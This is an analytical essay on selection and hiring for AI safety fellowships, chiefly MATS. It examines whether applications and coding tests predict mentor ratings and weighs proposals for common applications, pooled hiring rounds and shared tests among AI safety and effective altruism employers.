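The analysis advises MATS to stop sending streams the lowest-scoring 30% to 40% of the applicants they now receive, on the grounds that streams almost never rank these people. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this claim. Streams ranked 19% of the applicants in the bottom tenth and 30% of those in the third-lowest tenth. The table's figures imply that the bottom 30% made up 32 of the 130 empirical applicants whom streams ranked, or about a quarter.

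This is partly because some people with low scores reached the streams by side routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes several. One advanced 14 people with excellent coding tests, and streams ranked five of them. Another advanced 14 people who had failed the central review but had trained with a mentor who runs a separate selection process. Eight of them were ranked, perhaps by that mentor. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way. A cutoff might therefore be harmless for ordinary applicants if the side routes stayed open, but these groups are too small to be sure.

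### Does selection find good researchers?

A match treats each stream's ranking as correct, so its value depends partly on how well people can judge applicants. MATS has tested this by comparing information from applications with the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. The table combines figures from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* and MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

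| Cohort | Review of applications | Variation in ratings explained by applications | Average rating out of 10 | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Separate | Not given | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | Separate | 8% | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | Separate | 34% | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 (early 2026) | Partly central | 26% | 7.52 | 40% |

The analysis describes the figures in the third column as less than 25%, but two of the three are higher. All three probably overstate how well MATS could predict a new fellow's rating, because the model was fitted and tested on the same 55 to 67 people. However, only people who were admitted have ratings, so applications may still separate good candidates from poor ones quite well, even if they don't separate good fellows from slightly better ones.

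The same problem affects the best-known finding about MATS's old coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that in three cohorts the test predicted who got in, but its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. People who got in despite a weak coding score probably had other strengths, which would make the correlations understate the test's value, though the recommendation may still be right. The winter 2027 process still includes a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for some applicants.

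The ratings are a rough measure. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation. Mentors also chose the fellows they rate, which may make them generous.

MATS has seen no clear jump in quality from partial central review. The early 2026 cohort got the highest ratings, with 40% of fellows rated 8 or above, compared with about 26% in the three earlier cohorts combined. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large, but the mentors and rating forms also changed between cohorts, so the change in review may not have contributed to it.

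It is too early to judge the move from human reviewers to language models. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that human scores explained about 17% of the variation in mentors' ratings in two earlier cohorts, while a simple version of the automated review explained about 5%. MATS calls this comparison unfair because it left out most of the automated scoring.

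### Choosing a project after arrival

One part of MATS addresses the shortage of information by postponing the final choice. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations shared one stream with a single application that summer. Fellows joined the stream first, then heard dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start of the program. They had about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences, and they got their projects and main mentors starting in the second week.

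Matching fellows after they arrive means they can rank projects they have tried instead of descriptions they have read, and mentors can get a first impression of how someone works. It also replaces many separate applications with one. But fellows accept a place without knowing who their mentor will be, which may put off people who want to work with one particular researcher. MATS gives no figures on how many fellows in the pool got the project they wanted.

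Independent employers would find this arrangement harder to copy. MATS remains responsible for a fellow whom no mentor in the pool wants, and it pays the stipend whichever project the fellow joins. Several small nonprofits could share a pool only if a funder paid the fellows directly.

### Results from later cohorts

MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives the cohort's dates and describes its process, but MATS does not appear to have published the cohort's selection results. Offers for the winter 2027 cohort were due by mid-November 2026, and no figures have appeared for it either. Mentors have presumably now rated the summer 2026 fellows. Those ratings would allow the first test of fully central review, but they are not public.

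MATS should be able to learn faster than the residency match could, because it selects fellows three times a year and many people take part more than once. About a quarter of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have improved, or they may have been stronger to begin with. Being able to reapply in a few months also gives people less reason to accept a stream they don't want, provided MATS doesn't hold a refusal against them.

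## Attempts at shared hiring among AI safety and effective altruism employers

Unlike MATS, independent employers would have to set up a shared system together, and people in the effective altruism movement have proposed this several times since 2022. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and their organizations share funders, staff and applicants with AI safety organizations. For example, the movement's opportunities board advertises Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, an AI safety research program in Berkeley, California. Of the fellowship's 34 listed strategy and governance mentors, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, a large funder with roots in effective altruism.

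Most of the proposals are for a common application. Only one or two resemble a match.

### The proposals of 2022

In May 2022 Charles He published *Brief Presentation and Considerations for an EA Common Application*. A major grantmaker had nearly funded a common application that spring. The grantmaker would have paid an architect, a developer and a coordinator close to six figures each, and it offered to connect its own pool of candidates. The project's founder then left for personal reasons. Professors at Stanford, MIT and Penn State who study market design had expressed interest in helping for free.

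The proposal advises waiting before creating new shared tests, although they could save applicants a lot of time. It warns that a test might narrow the range of people who apply or spread myths about which backgrounds employers want. It also cites Triplebyte, whose technical assessment let software engineers skip some employers' screening. Triplebyte seemed to be relying less on assessment when the proposal was written, and it closed in 2023.

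A follow-up a month later, *EA Common App Development Further Encouragement*, suggested that employers also share trial tasks and interview questions. One commenter liked the idea of sharing applications but opposed sharing interviews, because a candidate who failed one might then fail everywhere. The commenter had not heard of employers getting too many candidates, and worried more that long forms scared people away. AI safety fellowships now get too many applicants, so a tool that makes applying easier could do more harm than it would have in 2022.

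The only proposal for a true clearinghouse is EA Public Interest Technology's *Job matching for software engineers/EAs*, an undated page of two sentences. It suggests using deferred acceptance to match job seekers with companies, nonprofits and governments, as the residency match does for doctors. It doesn't address how employers who hire at different times of year would join the same round. There is no sign that anyone built the clearinghouse.

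BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on catastrophic risks, later discussed a short "pre-application" for AI safety jobs, which would screen out people with little chance of being hired before they filled in a full application. This pre-application does not seem to exist either.

### Abraham Rowe's attempt

In February 2026 Anaeli V., who had applied for dozens of operations jobs (work such as finance, events and hiring) in six months, revived the idea of shared hiring. At least five AI-related organizations had been filling similar jobs at the end of 2025, and they asked nearly the same questions with different word limits. Anaeli V. had also twice completed a hiring process for a job that the organization then canceled. The proposed platform would store a candidate's answers to common questions and record how far they had got with each employer. If the candidate and employer agreed,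 it would also store short evaluations of the candidate's work tests.

Abraham Rowe, whose company runs hiring rounds for nonprofits, replied that he had explored something similar with a funder the year before. In his version, candidates would apply once and choose which organizations could see their materials. The service would interview or test some candidates, and an employer with a vacancy could pick from those it had vetted.

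Rowe surveyed several dozen organizations, and about 20 said they would use the system, at least for operations jobs. From their answers he estimated that it would save them 500 to 1,350 hours a year in total. A common form without vetting might save half that. He gave no figure for the hours needed to run the system but judged that they would exceed the hours saved.

The savings are small because they are spread over 20 employers, each of which would save about 25 to 68 hours a year if all took part. At 1,800 working hours a year, the total equals a quarter to three-quarters of one full-time employee's time. The three-person team planned in 2022 would have worked four to 11 times as many hours as these employers expected to save, though it was meant to do more than run a form. The estimate is uncertain because employers were guessing how they would use a service that didn't exist.

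Rowe gave several reasons for the poor result. Employers would have kept advertising their own jobs, partly to reach different kinds of candidates, and wanted applicants to go through the employer's own hiring process as well. A form that isn't tied to a particular job also attracts more applicants, many unsuited to any vacancy, and the service would have to screen them all.

Trust was also scarce, and most of the organizations willing to let Rowe's company vet candidates had already hired through it. Rowe thought the company had perhaps half the credibility it needed, even after several dozen hiring rounds, and that a newcomer would have very little.

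Organizations also worried that a central service would create a single point of failure, and this concern seems right. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects a good candidate 30% of the time. If three employers screen separately and their errors are independent, all three will reject that candidate less than 3% of the time. If they share one screener, the chance of being rejected by all three is 30%. Real employers read the same résumé and make some of the same mistakes, so the actual gap is smaller, but they do sometimes reach different decisions. Astra and ERA made offers to an applicant whom MATS had turned down.

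### Counting applicants' hours

Rowe compared the hours needed to run the service only with the hours employers would save. He noted that employers try to save their own time, not candidates' time, "whether or not this is a mistake." Anaeli V. accepted that a platform must suit employers first, since they decide whether to use it, but argued that employers also lose out when capable people give up. Employers could also save some time by rating an answer once instead of rereading it whenever the same person applied again.

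Adding applicants' hours could change the result. Anaeli V. assumed that 300 people apply for an operations job and spend 30 minutes each on the first form. Suppose also that:

- 20 employers each fill one such job a year, which makes 6,000 applications;
- the average applicant applies for three of the jobs, so there are 2,000 applicants;
- half of each form consists of questions that every employer asks;
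- running a common form, without vetting, takes 1,000 hours a year.

With separate forms, applicants spend 3,000 hours. With a common form, they spend 500 hours answering the shared questions once and 1,500 hours on the questions specific to each job, which saves 1,000 hours. People may apply for more jobs if applying becomes easier, so the last column assumes 50% more applications from the same people.

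| Hours per year | Same number of applications | 50% more applications |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by employers (half of Rowe's estimate) | 250 to 675 | 250 to 675 |
| Saved by applicants | 1,000 | 250 |
| Needed to run the service | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Net saving | 250 to 675 | −500 to −75 |

If only employers' time counts, the service loses time in both columns. If applicants' time also counts, the service saves time in the first column but not in the second. The second column also leaves out the work of reading 3,000 extra applications. But if an applicant's hour counts for half as much as an employer's, the result in the first column ranges from a loss of 250 hours to a gain of 175.

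These inputs are mostly guesses, so the table can't show whether a common application is worth building. It suggests that Rowe's conclusion depends on whose time is counted, and that a limit on applications may matter as much as the common form. A funder is the obvious party to pay for a system that saves applicants time, because no single employer has much reason to.

### Pooled hiring rounds

Aïda Lahlou, a recruiter, proposed going further in 2026. Several organizations would recruit through one competitive round, which would admit only as many candidates as there were jobs. A language model, supervised by a human panel, would then assign each successful candidate to the job that suited them best. Employers would have to promise to fill those jobs only through the round.

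Lahlou's plan is close to a clearinghouse, but the panel uses its own judgment instead of applying a rule to both sides' rankings. Suppose Ana and nonprofit P rank each other first, but the panel sends her to nonprofit Q because it thinks she would do more good there. Ana and P are then a blocking pair, and P has a reason to call her before the next round begins. Deferred acceptance would avoid this, but the panel could no longer place people where it thinks they would do the most good.

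Lahlou believes that a pooled round would take far less time to set up than the 500 to 1,350 hours Rowe's organizations would save. But Rowe's figures were for a common application with vetting, which employers would have used alongside their own searches. A pooled round that replaced those searches could save each employer more time, but would probably attract fewer employers.

High Impact Professionals, which runs a talent directory, had discussed a common application with Coefficient Giving and Rowe's company. A High Impact Professionals representative told Lahlou they had concluded that even operations jobs varied too much for this to work well. Lahlou disagrees. She guesses that separate hiring might raise a candidate's fit with an organization from 90% to 95%, which she thinks isn't worth the time. A nonprofit hiring its only operations manager might well decide that a slightly better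 fit is worth the time.

Lahlou points to the British civil service and to Oxford and Cambridge, where applicants accept a demanding selection process without knowing exactly where they will end up. But in each case one institution is responsible for all the places, as with MATS and the US Army. She suggests that three animal advocacy nonprofits could hire generalists together as a first trial, which would avoid much of the difficulty of lacking such an institution. If they recorded the hours they spent, they would produce better evidence than any of these estimates.

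### What fellowships already share

AI safety fellowships have gone further than these proposals in some ways, mostly without announcing it. The blogger yeedrag, the applicant who logged 60 hours, wrote in December 2025 that Astra took both their coding score and their references from MATS. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists a coding test and a check of at least two references, and MATS describes its own assessments, but neither page confirms this or mentions the other program. The arrangement may have ended after that season, since MATS has changed its tests.

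Employers can also end up using the same test result without any agreement between them. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who had recently taken a test from the company CodeSignal for a job at Anthropic and sent the same score to MATS. This avoids part of the single-failure problem, because each employer decides how much weight to give the score. Yeedrag got full marks on the MATS test but no offer, and knew people who had got in with much lower scores.

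Constellation, the Berkeley research center that runs Astra, has a role in at least three fellowships. Anthropic says Constellation is the "official recruiting partner" for its fellows program and manages applications and interviews. OpenAI (2026) gives a Constellation email address for questions about applying to its safety fellowship. Constellation confirms that it collaborates with both companies on these programs.

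| | Astra | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | May 3, 2026 | May 3, 2026 | January 12, 2026 |
| Dates | September 2026 to February 2027 | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | Four months from May or July 2026 |
| Stipend | $8,400 a month | Monthly; amount given on the application form | $3,850 a week |
| Constellation's role | Runs the program | Answers questions about applying and provides workspace | Manages applications and interviews |

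Astra and OpenAI therefore had the same deadline and nearly the same dates, which is much of what a matching system would need. But none of these pages has a shared application for all three programs or mentions Constellation passing strong candidates from one to another.

Constellation may be better placed to offer this than anyone else, because two competing AI companies already trust it with their applicants. But it also runs Astra and might want to keep the best candidates there. It would need to keep the programs' decisions separate and, for antitrust reasons, prevent each company from learning the other's plans for pay. Newcomers might also have doubts, because Constellation encourages Astra applicants to include a reference from within its network when possible, which is harder for people from outside the field.

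### Passing on strong rejected applicants

Many programs send everyone they reject the same letter, however close they came, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow proposes that programs write recommendations for the strongest applicants they reject. Each recommendation would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why the program had no place for them, and suggest that other programs fast-track them. Zurek similarly suggests in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that applicants who narrowly miss a place go straight to another program's second round.

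Writing letters for all 63 people on MATS's summer 2026 waitlist would take only 21 hours, at 20 minutes each. The letters would give employers the kind of recommendation they say they trust.

A less obvious drawback of letters is that other programs, once they know MATS writes them, may think less of a MATS applicant who doesn't have one. Charles He anticipates this problem in his proposal, warning that unfavorable information about candidates can leak out indirectly. Programs could reduce the harm by never asking whether someone had applied elsewhere, though in a small field they would often know anyway.

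No program mentions such letters on its application page, but informal referrals are common. Rowe gets three to five emails a month asking him to suggest candidates, and typically names runners-up who have agreed to it. High Impact Professionals' directory also shows where candidates have been finalists, if they consent. Anaeli V. ticked the box allowing employers to share an application whenever there was one, but never heard from another organization as a result. Both accounts can be true, because recruiters refer candidates to other recruiters they know, and candidates can't see whether anyone has mentioned them.

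### From operations staff to researchers

The organizations Rowe surveyed were much less willing to use a common application for other kinds of work, and for many of those jobs they hardly wanted it. This suggests that employers filling permanent research jobs would be even less interested. Researchers may also need a common application less, because they can show papers and code to any employer, whereas most operations work stays inside the organization that paid for it.

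Sharing a test would save fellowship applicants more time, because the tests take much longer than an operations form. In the example above, a common form saved each applicant half an hour. If 200 people each applied to three fellowships that each required a four-hour coding test, about the length of MATS's, sharing one test would save each person eight hours, or 1,600 hours in total.

However, the programs would have to want the same test. According to yeedrag, MATS tested how well applicants could change existing code, LASR Labs asked about the fundamentals of machine learning, and Astra gave applicants five hours to investigate a research question. Some of these differences may be habit, and some probably reflect what the programs need. If the programs did agree on a test, they could all be relying on a poor one, since the old coding test at MATS did not predict mentors' ratings.
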